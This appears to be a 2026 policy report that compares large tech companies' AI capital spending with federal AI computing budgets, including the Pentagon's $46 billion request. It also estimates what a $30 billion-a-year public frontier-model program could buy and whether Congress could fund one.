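Pauses in training have been too short to change spending much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic still owes its cloud suppliers guaranteed minimum payments and needs computing to serve customers. A long pause across the industry could reduce orders for new data centers, and Fitzgerald's trillion-dollar forecast depends on there being no serious "pacing" of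 this kind.

A drop in developers' revenue would be more damaging. Long noted in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting prices to compete with each other, which could make it harder for them to pay for the computing they had ordered.

### What holds spending up

Signed contracts make a sudden collapse in spending less likely. Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The commitments cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and run past 2031. Over six years, they would average $154 billion a year, about three-quarters of Alphabet's expected capex for 2026.

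These commitments don't set a firm minimum for capex, because they include electricity and video rights, which are operating costs, and some equipment that Alphabet will resell. Hardware payments may also fall due sooner than they would if spread evenly, and suppliers sometimes agree to renegotiate when a large customer is in trouble. Still, commitments of this size would make a deep cut in 2027 expensive.

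Alphabet has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations for data centers and power equipment. These guarantees don't add to Alphabet's capacity, but if the tenants of those data centers failed to pay, it could owe money just as demand for its own computing was falling.

Demand for cloud computing is the best reason to expect spending to grow. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39 percent to $46.0 billion, and Microsoft's Azure revenue rose 48 percent to $33.2 billion (Bishop 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). At that rate, the three businesses together bring in about $440 billion a year. Goldman estimates that the five companies need around $300 billion a year of AI revenue over the next few years to break even, but much of the $440 billion comes from ordinary computing and storage.

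Amazon and Alphabet also have large backlogs of contracts for services they have yet to deliver. *Cash Flow "Burned Through"* (Bao, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud backlog is $578 billion. Alphabet's total backlog is $567.7 billion, which includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. These contracts are only as reliable as the customers, and FactSet warns that the hyperscalers depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic. If investors stopped funding AI developers, the hyperscalers' backlogs and their ability to borrow could shrink together.

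Another reason to expect spending to last, according to FactSet, is that servers and processors need regular replacement and make up about 60 percent of the companies' capital spending, up from 43 percent in 2022. Replacement will matter more in the 2030s than in 2027, because with a six-year life, the servers due for replacement in 2027 date from 2021, when the companies bought far fewer.

### Three cases for 2027

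The cases start from $815 billion, the midpoint of the five companies' expected total for 2026. The growth case uses Goldman's rate of 54 percent, and the fall of one third is an illustration of a severe downturn, not a forecast. Each case has three ratios because federal research funding for 2027 isn't settled:

- $194 billion is what Congress provided for 2026 through annual appropriations.
- $238 billion adds the reconciliation money planned for 2026.
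- $306 billion assumes that the Pentagon receives all the research money it requested for 2027 and that civilian agencies keep their 2026 funding.

| Case for 2027 | Five-company capex | Average quarter compared with the third quarter of 2026 | Ratio to $194 billion | Ratio to $238 billion | Ratio to $306 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by one third | $543 billion | 43% lower | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
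| No growth | $815 billion | 15% lower | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Grows by 54% | $1,255 billion | 31% higher | 6.5 | 5.3 | 4.1 |

The no-growth case, in which the 2027 total equals the 2026 total, requires quarterly spending to fall. A full year at the pace of the third quarter of 2026 would come to $956 billion, so quarterly spending would have to drop 15 percent from that pace and stay there.

Growth is the most likely of the three cases, given the companies' statements, their signed contracts and the rise in cloud revenue. It is also the only one in which the four largest companies clearly need outside money, so growth could plausibly fall between zero and 54 percent even if demand stays strong. At 54 percent, the companies' investment would exceed the Pentagon's entire 2026 budget of about $1.01 trillion.

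Capex stays above federal research funding in every case. It would have to fall 71 percent from its 2026 level to match the $238 billion figure for federal research, or 62 percent to match the $306 billion figure. A 71 percent fall would take capex below its 2024 level.

The comparison is closer if it includes only US investment. If the companies' capex fell by a third and half of it went abroad, about $272 billion would remain in the United States. That is more than the $238 billion for federal research, but less than the $306 billion it would reach if the Pentagon's request were fully funded. Federal research would come out ahead only with a severe downturn, a large foreign share and full funding of that request.

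A downturn could still help a federal program by making chips, power equipment and construction crews easier to get. But the companies would keep what they had already built, including about $1.27 trillion of investment from 2025 and 2026.

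## How to work out what a federal program would need to match

OpenAI will probably spend $25 billion to $36 billion in 2026 on computing to research and train models. That is only 3 to 4 percent of what the five companies will invest this year, but it is the most sensible target for a federal program to build frontier models. The companies' total capex includes much that such a program would never need, such as Amazon's warehouses, Meta's advertising systems and the servers that handle paying users' requests.

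### How much of the capex goes to AI

Amazon discloses the most. Its capex in 2025 was $134.7 billion, of which its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $96.5 billion, or 72 percent. AWS's share was 65 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Excluding Amazon's non-AWS capex lowers the five-company total for 2025 from $452 billion to $414 billion, which still includes AWS's ordinary storage and computing.

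Alphabet reported that 65 percent of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking. That figure doesn't show how much went to AI, because those servers may handle search queries, YouTube videos or Gemini. Platformonomics calls Alphabet the most opaque of the four largest spenders about where the money goes, and warns against assigning its capital spending to any one business.

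None of the five companies discloses how much of its capex goes to AI, how much of that goes to frontier models, or how that frontier spending is split between training models and running them for customers, so any precise figure for the AI share of capex is an outside estimate.

Counting chips in use gives a better idea of the frontier share than capex does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

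| Developer | Computing in December 2025, million H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Total | 6.1 | |

Epoch AI estimates the world's AI computing at about 20 million H100 equivalents, so these five developers used around 30 percent of it. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If the other four did the same, research and training used about 15 percent of the world's total.

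The OpenAI estimate is the most reliable of the five. OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its computing draws, and Epoch AI converts that into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The Anthropic estimate relies on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much power it thought Anthropic had. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but its cloud bill for the year was only 42 percent as large as OpenAI's. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because it is unclear how much of their parent companies' computing they get.

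### What a leading developer spends on computing

OpenAI's cloud computing bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year (Quartz, 2026).

If half of that $50 billion goes to research and training, as in 2025, they get $25 billion. Subtracting the projected cost of serving users instead leaves $36 billion. The research firm Sacra puts that cost at $14.1 billion in 2026, up from $8.4 billion in 2025. The lower figure for research and training is more likely, because Sacra's projection looks out of date. OpenAI's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $12.4 billion, almost as much as in all of 2025, and more revenue usually means more computing to serve customers.

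Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on computing to serve users, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Sacra's *Anthropic*, citing the company's amended stock market filing, puts spending on computing and infrastructure at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter. At that quarter's pace, a full year would cost $39 billion.

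That line in Anthropic's accounts covers both research and serving users. If research still took 60 percent of it, as in 2025, research would cost about $24 billion a year. But revenue has grown much faster than the computing bill, which suggests customers now use a larger share of the computing. If research took only a third, it would cost $13 billion.

| $ billion a year | All computing | Research and training | Serving users |
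|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 16.3 | about 8 | about 8 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | about 50 | 25–36 | 14–25 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic, at the pace of the third quarter of 2026 | 39 | 13–24 | 16–26 |

Neither company publishes what it spends on final training runs, which produce the models it releases. Epoch AI has estimated this spending for OpenAI's 2024 models, excluding the trial runs that developers use to test a design. It concluded that most of OpenAI's research computing that year went to experiments and other research, and it has found the same pattern at other developers. A federal budget that covered only the final run would therefore leave out most of the cost of developing the model.

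According to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), OpenAI's total spending in 2025 was about $34 billion, including roughly $19 billion in research and development expense. The research and development figure, which includes salaries, is more than twice what OpenAI spent on research computing.

### Three possible targets

| Target | 2026 | Later |
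|---|---|---|
| Capex of all five companies | $800–830 billion | $1.1–1.3 trillion in 2027 |
| Capex of the largest single company | $160–220 billion | $220–300 billion in 2027 |
| Research and training computing of one leading developer | $25–36 billion | $35–90 billion a year by 2030 |

Matching the spending of all five companies would mean duplicating an industry, including its retail and advertising businesses. I know of no public program that would need to do this, so the combined figure is mainly useful for showing how much competition there is for chips and power.

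A government that wanted its own general-purpose cloud could reasonably aim to match the spending of the largest single company, Amazon. The upper figure for 2026 is Amazon's own cash forecast, and the lower one assumes that AWS gets 72 percent of it, as in 2025. The range for 2027 runs from Amazon's 2026 forecast to the $300 billion reported for Alphabet.

The third target suits a program that aims to build frontier models. Its 2026 range is based on OpenAI, which probably had the most computing of any developer at the end of 2025. The later range is much less certain. Its low end is half of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes in the twelve months from October 2026 under contracts almost all for computing and infrastructure, or about $35 billion. Its high end is based on OpenAI's projection of nearly $440 billion in training costs by the end of the decade, as reported in The Decoder's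 *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. That averages about $88 billion a year from 2026 to 2030.

Capex and a developer's computing bill, which is mostly rent, have to be converted into capacity before they can be compared.

### From dollars to gigawatts

The industry measures large data centers by the electrical power they can draw. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of that, $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for everything else, including buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and land.

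Other estimates range from $35 billion per gigawatt, by the brokerage Bernstein, to Nvidia's $50 billion to $60 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein thinks Nvidia's figure reflects future, more expensive generations of chips. Some of the remaining gap may depend on whether a gigawatt refers to the servers' power or the whole site's. A data center needs about 14 percent more power than its servers do, mainly for cooling, so $44 billion per gigawatt of server power is about $39 billion per gigawatt for the whole site.

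Epoch AI uses a figure of 2,090 watts per Nvidia GB200 chip, so a gigawatt of servers holds about 480,000 chips. Each has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, for a total of 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Bernstein estimates that the computing hardware in a rack of 72 GB200s costs $3.4 million, or about $47,000 per chip.

To turn the purchase price into a yearly cost, Epoch AI uses the same formula as a loan with equal payments:

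yearly cost = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly return that investors expect and n is the life of the equipment in years. With Epoch AI's assumptions, the yearly cost is 24 percent of the price for servers and 13 percent for buildings. In its model, a one-gigawatt data center costs a total of $8.5 billion a year.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. A gigawatt of servers running at 71 percent of capacity, with 14 percent added for cooling and other needs, uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, based on Epoch AI's inputs. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $0.59 billion.

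Hardware lifespan matters far more. The yearly cost is about $13 billion if servers last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. Alphabet generally assumes six years. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* uses three, on the grounds that data center chips often last only that long. For a program meant to stay at the frontier, chips can also become obsolete while they still work. AI chips' performance per dollar improves by 37 percent a year, according to Epoch AI figures quoted by Tech Jacks Solutions. At that rate, the same money buys 2.6 times as much computing after three years and 6.6 times as much after six.

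Renting computing capacity costs more than owning it. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, so it averaged between 1.1 and 1.25 gigawatts. Dividing its $16.3 billion bill for the year by that average gives $13 billion to $14.5 billion per gigawatt. At this price, the $25 billion to $36 billion that OpenAI spends on research and training in 2026 would rent 1.7 to 2.8 gigawatts. At $44 billion per gigawatt, building that much capacity would cost $75 billion to $120 billion.

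### What $30 billion a year for three years buys

A budget of $30 billion a year is near the middle of the range for OpenAI's research and training computing. The example below assumes that the government builds its own data centers, on these terms:

1. Construction and hardware cost $44 billion per gigawatt. The first sites take two years to build, so nothing runs until the third year. The largest private sites go from empty land to operation in slightly less time, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.
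2. Researchers and engineers cost $3 billion a year, enough for 3,000 people at $1 million each. This is modest. After research computing, OpenAI's 2025 research expense left roughly $11 billion for pay and other costs.
3. Each working gigawatt costs $1 billion a year to run. Electricity accounts for $0.6 billion, and the other $0.4 billion is an allowance for maintenance, site staff and water.
4. Servers last six years. Once they are working, the program sets aside a sixth of their price each year to replace them.

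| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Power and operations | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Set aside for replacement | 0 | 0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| New data centers and hardware | 27.0 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 73.7 |
| Total | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 90.0 |
| Capacity paid for so far, gigawatts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | |
| Capacity working during the year, gigawatts | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | |

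The $90 billion pays for 1.7 gigawatts, slightly less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If servers last only three years, the program has to set aside twice as much for replacement, and capacity falls to 1.5 gigawatts. Construction cost affects capacity more. At Bernstein's figure of $35 billion per gigawatt, the program gets about 2.1 gigawatts, and at the top of Nvidia's range it gets about 1.2.

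With GB200 chips, 1.7 gigawatts would support about 2 million H100 equivalents. But the program would buy newer chips, and two years of improvement at 37 percent a year would raise the figure to about 3.8 million if newer hardware costs no more per gigawatt. Rising memory prices make that uncertain.

After three years, keeping the 1.7 gigawatts running and up to date would still take about $13 billion a year, including staff. The smaller system with three-year servers would take about $20 billion a year.

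The 1.2 gigawatts operating in the third year would be comparable to one of the largest private sites of 2026. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five data centers of at least one gigawatt to come online in 2026, each with a different operator. xAI aimed to get the fastest of them, Colossus 2 in Memphis, to that size in 12 months. The largest site in Epoch AI's database at the time, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion. The program's construction budget would pay for about two sites at that price.

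Private sites won't stay that size. The record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If that growth continued, the record would rise more than fivefold during the two years the government spent building. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports that an earlier Epoch AI study of 500 systems found the leading data center could cost $200 billion within a few years. At that price, the whole $90 billion would pay for less than half of it.

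Renting would get the program started sooner. After paying its staff, it would have $27 billion a year, enough to rent about 2 gigawatts at OpenAI's 2025 prices. If suppliers had that much available, the program could use it all from the first year instead of waiting until the third for 1.2 gigawatts. But it would own nothing at the end, and would need another $27 billion the next year.

### Would the government be a minor participant?

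Spending of $30 billion a year is tiny compared with total capex, but it could still matter if it all went to one project. Private computing is divided among rival developers. OpenAI, the largest, had only 28 percent of the five developers' total at the end of 2025, and about half of that went to serving users. A single government project with no customers to serve could use all of its 1.2 gigawatts for research and training, more than the roughly 0.95 gigawatts OpenAI had for those purposes at the end of 2025.

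This comparison doesn't account for how much OpenAI may grow before the federal sites open. A program that began spending in October 2027 would open its first sites in October 2029. OpenAI's capacity has roughly tripled each year, and its computing budget for 2026 is again about three times the previous year's. If capacity triples too, OpenAI will end 2026 with about 5.7 gigawatts, half of which would be 2.9 gigawatts. The federal program would open almost three years later with less than half of that.

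Customers also help pay for the research, so serving them is less of a handicap than it looks. In early 2025 Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents, according to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*. The figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, but revenue of $17.0 billion still covered the whole computing bill, including research. Developers can also move some of their computing from customers to research if a rival gets ahead, while a government that already used all of its computing for research would have no such reserve.

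From 2026 to 2030, OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in, so it depends on investors. Williams (2026) writes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its computing commitments, and thinks demand for its products may be nearing saturation. If private money ran short, a public program with secure funding could narrow the gap with private developers, and it could probably rent the computing capacity they gave up.

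Until then, the government would have to compete for the same chips and data centers. Anthropic expects to incur half of its roughly $900 billion of commitments before 2031. Even so, it had to buy $5.0 billion of computing at short notice in the third quarter, about half its computing bill. That capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multiyear contracts, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to replace it with cheaper capacity from its dedicated data centers as they open. A government that started buying in 2027 would also have to pay extra or wait, unless it used legal powers to get capacity ahead of other buyers. Using those powers would speed up the federal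 program partly by slowing down the companies it was trying to match.

The need to renew hardware widens the gap further. Private developers add new chips every year, so the average age of their equipment stays low while they grow. If a program had only a single three-year construction budget, its servers would all age together. After six years, they would do less than a sixth of the work new ones could do for the same money.

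A budget of $30 billion a year would probably buy a serious research program that could train its own large models but would trail the leading developers. Concentrating the money makes up for spending much less in total, but not for starting late against competitors that triple their capacity each year. The government would need to spend about $125 billion on construction and hardware in the program's first two years, or more than $60 billion a year, to open in 2029 with the 2.9 gigawatts that OpenAI may have for research by the end of 2026.

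## What the federal government spends on AI computing now

Congress provided $1.12 billion for the Department of Energy's main civilian computing program in 2026, less than 1 percent of what Meta expects to invest that year. The Pentagon requested $46 billion for AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027, but Congress had provided none of it by December 8, 2026.

### The Department of Energy's computers

The Office of Science's computing program pays for supercomputers at several national laboratories, including Argonne in Illinois and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. It also funds research in mathematics and computer science, and the network that connects the laboratories. Much of the work on the supercomputers is scientific simulation, so the program's $1.12 billion total overstates its spending on AI.

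The administration has also requested, but not yet received, $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. That is more than the 2027 request for the whole computing program, so either part of it comes from elsewhere in the department's budget or it covers more than one year. Adding the two figures could count some of the money twice.

The Genesis Mission is harder to price. The executive order that created it could not fund it, because only Congress can appropriate money. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million of investments for the mission, about what Meta spends on capex in 20 hours at its 2026 rate. The 2025 reconciliation act had already given the department $150 million for scientific AI models. The $320 million may include some of that money, so adding the two amounts could count it twice.

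The department also signed agreements that month with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The agreements partly address the objection that the mission has no way to bring in private developers. They also suggest that the laboratories expect, at least for now, to use the companies' models in their research rather than build competing ones.

### Machines that companies help pay for

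The government used to buy its largest scientific computers outright. Frontier, which Oak Ridge put into service in 2022, cost about $600 million, which Congress appropriated over several years.

In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD for two computers at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery. A department official told Reuters that the laboratory would host the computers, the companies would supply the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. The $1 billion combines public and private money, so it isn't an appropriation and doesn't belong in a federal budget total.

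The same month, Nvidia and Oracle announced two machines for Argonne, also with company investment. The larger one, Solstice, is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Bernstein estimates that Blackwell systems cost $47,000 per chip, which would put Solstice's hardware at about $4.7 billion, more than four times the Office of Science's annual computing budget. To buy Solstice from that budget, the department would have had to close most of what the program already runs.

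If Solstice is built as planned, it will have the computing power of roughly 250,000 H100s. OpenAI had about seven times as much at the end of 2025.

These arrangements make federal budgets a poor measure of the computing at national laboratories. A machine can be far larger than the public money behind it could buy, but the government may control only part of its computing time. If Oracle buys the chips for a computer at Argonne, a tally that includes both Oracle's capex and the computer as federal investment also counts the chips twice.

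Sharing machines with a company would save money for a public frontier program but make it less independent. The laboratory can bargain because it contributes a site, power and staff, all of which are scarce. But the company that supplies the hardware can decide how much to supply and when, and it may want its share of the machine most when the government does too.

### Computing for universities and federal AI research

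The National AI Research Resource is meant to give university researchers computing, data and models that they can't afford. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. At its 2026 rate, Meta spends that annual amount on capex in a little over one day.

Only a much smaller pilot exists, which the National Science Foundation started in January 2024. The foundation requested $30 million for it in fiscal 2025. Companies contributed much of the computing. Nvidia pledged $30 million of computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million of cloud credits.

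Federal spending on AI research is larger, but most of it doesn't go to computers. The 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index puts civilian agencies' AI research and development at $1.8 billion in fiscal 2023, or about 6 percent of Meta's capex that year. This figure depends on what agencies label as AI, and it includes grants that pay for professors and students. It also overlaps with the budgets of the National Science Foundation and the Office of Science, so it can't be added to theirs.

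### What the Pentagon's $46 billion covers

Press reports on the Pentagon's 2027 request variously put its AI infrastructure at $4.2 billion, $29.5 billion and $46 billion. The $46 billion is the total and includes both of the smaller figures. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks it down into three parts, all of them mandatory money:

| Part of the request | Who would spend it | Kind of money | $ billion |
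|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | Office of the Secretary | Procurement | 29.5 |
| Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure | Defense Information Systems Agency | Procurement | 4.2 |
| Facilities and operations for the same effort | Defense Information Systems Agency | Operation and maintenance | 12.3 |
| Total | | | 46.0 |

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the Pentagon's networks. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports that the agency's $4.2 billion budget line had no money in 2025 or 2026.

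The names make the figures easy to confuse. The Pentagon uses "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure" for both the $46 billion total and the $4.2 billion line. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* calls the whole $46 billion a "sovereign AI arsenal," while the Pentagon uses "AI Arsenal" in its budget book for the $29.5 billion. Adding the three press figures as if they were separate programs gives $79.7 billion, which is $33.7 billion too much because the $46 billion already includes the other two.

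Two other figures come close to these but include unrelated items:

- The budget line that holds the AI Arsenal has $30.5 billion of mandatory money. The extra $1 billion is for the National Security Investment Fund, which would invest in manufacturing, energy and other industries, according to the Department of War's *Procurement, Defense-Wide* (2026).
- Federal Budget IQ's *DISA's Expanding Budget* gives $12.4 billion for the agency's operation and maintenance. That includes $85 million for facility repairs under a separate part of the mandatory request.

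Greenberg Traurig also gives a total of $58.5 billion, which adds the military's joint command-and-control network to AI.

### What the money would buy

The $29.5 billion would pay for new data centers at several sites and their first chips and supercomputers. The buildings would be hardened against attack and accredited for the most sensitive intelligence. The Department of War now buys its AI chips in scattered clusters, an approach it calls inefficient and unsustainable.

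DISA's $4.2 billion would go to equipment such as modular data centers, power systems for server racks, cabling and encryption devices, according to VOI's *Pentagon Submits Rp797 Trillion Budget to Build Centralized AI Ecosystem*. The agency's $12.3 billion in operation and maintenance money would go to strengthening existing facilities, improving their cooling and raising their security to the standard for classified work. A company would count some of this spending as capex.

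At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, the AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion would build about 0.67 gigawatts, roughly a third of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The actual capacity would probably be lower, because hardened and secure buildings cost more than ordinary ones. The Pentagon also plans to divide the capacity among several sites, which makes it harder to use for a single very large training run.

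The request is close to one year of the $30 billion program in the previous section, but that program had three years of funding and a budget for upkeep. If servers last six years, replacing the AI Arsenal's would cost about $3.4 billion a year, and running the sites about $0.7 billion more. The Pentagon's regular budget plan doesn't cover this upkeep in the same budget line, which has just $1.2 billion from 2028 to 2031 and also pays for other equipment. The money could instead come from DISA's budget or another mandatory request.

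The Pentagon already has a shared supercomputing program for its researchers and engineers, which is tiny by comparison. The High Performance Computing Modernization Program had $231 million in 2025 and received $237 million for 2026, according to the Department of War. The 2027 request would cut it by 9 percent, to $215 million, while seeking 137 times that much for the AI Arsenal. (The 2025 figure is what the budget book lists as "actual," meaning the authority the program ended up with, not the cash it paid out.)

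### Running models or developing them

Most of the planned computers appear to be for using AI rather than developing frontier models. The Pentagon wants regional computing centers with its combatant commands (the headquarters that direct operations in each part of the world) and computers in containers that troops can take into the field. These suit a military that needs to run finished models near its operations, even when its links to the United States fail. Developing a frontier model, by contrast, takes a lot of computing concentrated in a few places and a large research staff.

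The Pentagon has been getting its most capable models from companies. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* connects the request to the Pentagon's effort to use commercial models in battle management, threat detection and supply chains. A government-owned data center would let the Pentagon run such models on secret data without depending on a commercial cloud, though companies would still develop the models.

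There is some evidence of a larger ambition. The plan includes a "strategic training core," but the budget overview doesn't make clear whether this means adapting existing models to military data or training new ones from scratch. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would support AI across the federal government, so a civilian program might be able to use it.

The more modest reading seems more likely because none of the $46 billion is in the research accounts, where the Pentagon would normally budget for developing a new model. The largest AI development line listed by name in those accounts is Alpha-1, with a 2027 request of $1.47 billion. About a third of that is mandatory money for projects such as automating cyber operations, intelligence reports and maintenance. A separate $2.4 billion request for "AI-enabled deterrence" is classified, so its purpose is unclear.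 Even if both requests went entirely to frontier models, the $3.9 billion total would be less than half of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2025.

This also affects the comparisons with military research in earlier sections. The $343.7 billion requested for the research accounts doesn't include the AI Arsenal, the Pentagon's largest AI investment.

### What Congress did with the request

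Because the Pentagon put all $46 billion in its mandatory request, the regular defense bill could fund the Pentagon's entire discretionary request and still provide nothing for these lines. Something similar happened to DISA in the House. The Appropriations Committee fully funded the agency's discretionary request, but Federal Budget IQ noted that Congress did not yet have a bill for the mandatory part. The committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists support for the president's executive order on advanced AI among the bill's priorities, but that does not mean the bill funds these data centers.

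The mandatory money would have to come from a reconciliation bill. In July, House Republicans proposed a framework with $60 billion for defense, compared with the $350 billion the administration wanted. *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the House adopted the framework's budget resolution by two votes, but the Senate didn't vote on one before the midterm elections. A budget resolution only sets the terms for later legislation, so the House vote provided no money. If the AI lines had received the same share of the $60 billion as they have of the full request, they would have gotten about $7.9 billion.

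Funding for AI infrastructure could also have come from the nearly $69 billion of mandatory requests that the Senate Appropriations Committee moved into its draft defense bill in November. It is unclear whether any of that is for AI infrastructure, but the full $46 billion probably wouldn't fit. The draft has $9.4 billion for Golden Dome items from the mandatory request and $47.2 billion for additional munitions, almost the same as the $47.0 billion for munitions in the mandatory request. If the committee took its munitions money from that request, only about $12 billion would be left for everything else.

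By then, funding through reconciliation was becoming less likely. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). He thought a smaller bill would have to address the costs of operations in Venezuela and Iran. His view matters because the armed services committees would write the defense part of such a bill. Data centers would have to compete for that money with replacements for munitions the military has used.

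Temporary funding at 2026 levels doesn't pay for the AI Arsenal either, because it had no money in 2026. The Pentagon may be able to buy some AI computers with money from other accounts, but it can't count on the $46 billion for data center contracts.

### Compared with one company

This table compares each request with $140 billion, the midpoint of Meta's capex guidance for 2026. A dash means there is no separate figure.

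| Program | Provided for 2026, $ billion | Requested for 2027, $ billion | Request as a share of Meta's 2026 capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science computing program | 1.12 | 1.11 | 0.8% |
| AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge | — | 1.2 | 0.9% |
| Pentagon's existing supercomputing program | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.2% |
| Alpha-1 | 0.65 | 1.47 | 1% |
| AI Arsenal | 0 | 29.5 | 21% |
| DISA equipment line | 0 | 4.2 | 3% |
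| DISA facilities and operations for AI | — | 12.3 | 9% |

Alpha-1's 2026 figure includes $250 million that the Pentagon planned to take from the 2025 reconciliation act.

The AI Arsenal is the only program here on the scale of a large company's investment. Its $29.5 billion is about 13 percent of Amazon's 2026 guidance and slightly more than Oracle spent from June to August 2026. But comparing the program with a single year of capex overstates the Pentagon's relative spending, because Greenberg Traurig describes the $46 billion as a multiyear investment. Spread over three years, the $46 billion would come to about $15 billion a year, or 11 percent of Meta's 2026 capex.

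Congress has actually provided much less. The three programs in the table with 2026 funding received a total of about $2.0 billion, which is as much as Meta invests in a little over five days. Some of the federal money is for research and software.

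## How to test whether Congress could appropriate the money

Congress could plausibly provide about $8 billion more a year for AI computing, or a one-time sum of $30 billion to $46 billion. It has not recently given a new program $30 billion or more every year. Funding a program on the scale of Meta's or Amazon's capital spending, $140 billion to $220 billion a year, would take a national emergency or something close to it.

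"Plausible" is a loose word, so the test here has three conditions:

- Precedent: since the start of 2022, Congress has provided at least half as much new money for one purpose, over a similar period.
- Route: a procedure that could provide the money is still open.
- Displacement: the sum would not use up most of an existing budget.

The starting date leaves out the pandemic, when Congress spent on a scale it hasn't approached since. The test also doesn't measure whether Congress wants such a program, so a sum can pass the test and never reach a vote.

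### Five yearly sums

The largest sum in this table is the midpoint of what the five companies will probably invest in 2026. Without Oracle, it would be about $730 billion.

| Yearly sum | What it equals | Share of 2026 military research accounts | Share of all discretionary spending | Share of projected 2027 deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8.4 billion | A doubling of the Office of Science | 6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
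| $30–46 billion | The Pentagon's AI requests | 20–31% | 1.7–2.6% | 1.6–2.4% |
| $140 billion | Meta's 2026 capex | 94% | 8% | 7% |
| $220 billion | Amazon's 2026 capex | 148% | 12% | 12% |
| $815 billion | The five companies' 2026 capex | 548% | 45% | 43% |

The military research column uses the $148.6 billion that Congress enacted for 2026. Adding the reconciliation money raises the total to $210.4 billion, and Meta's capital spending equals 67 percent of that.

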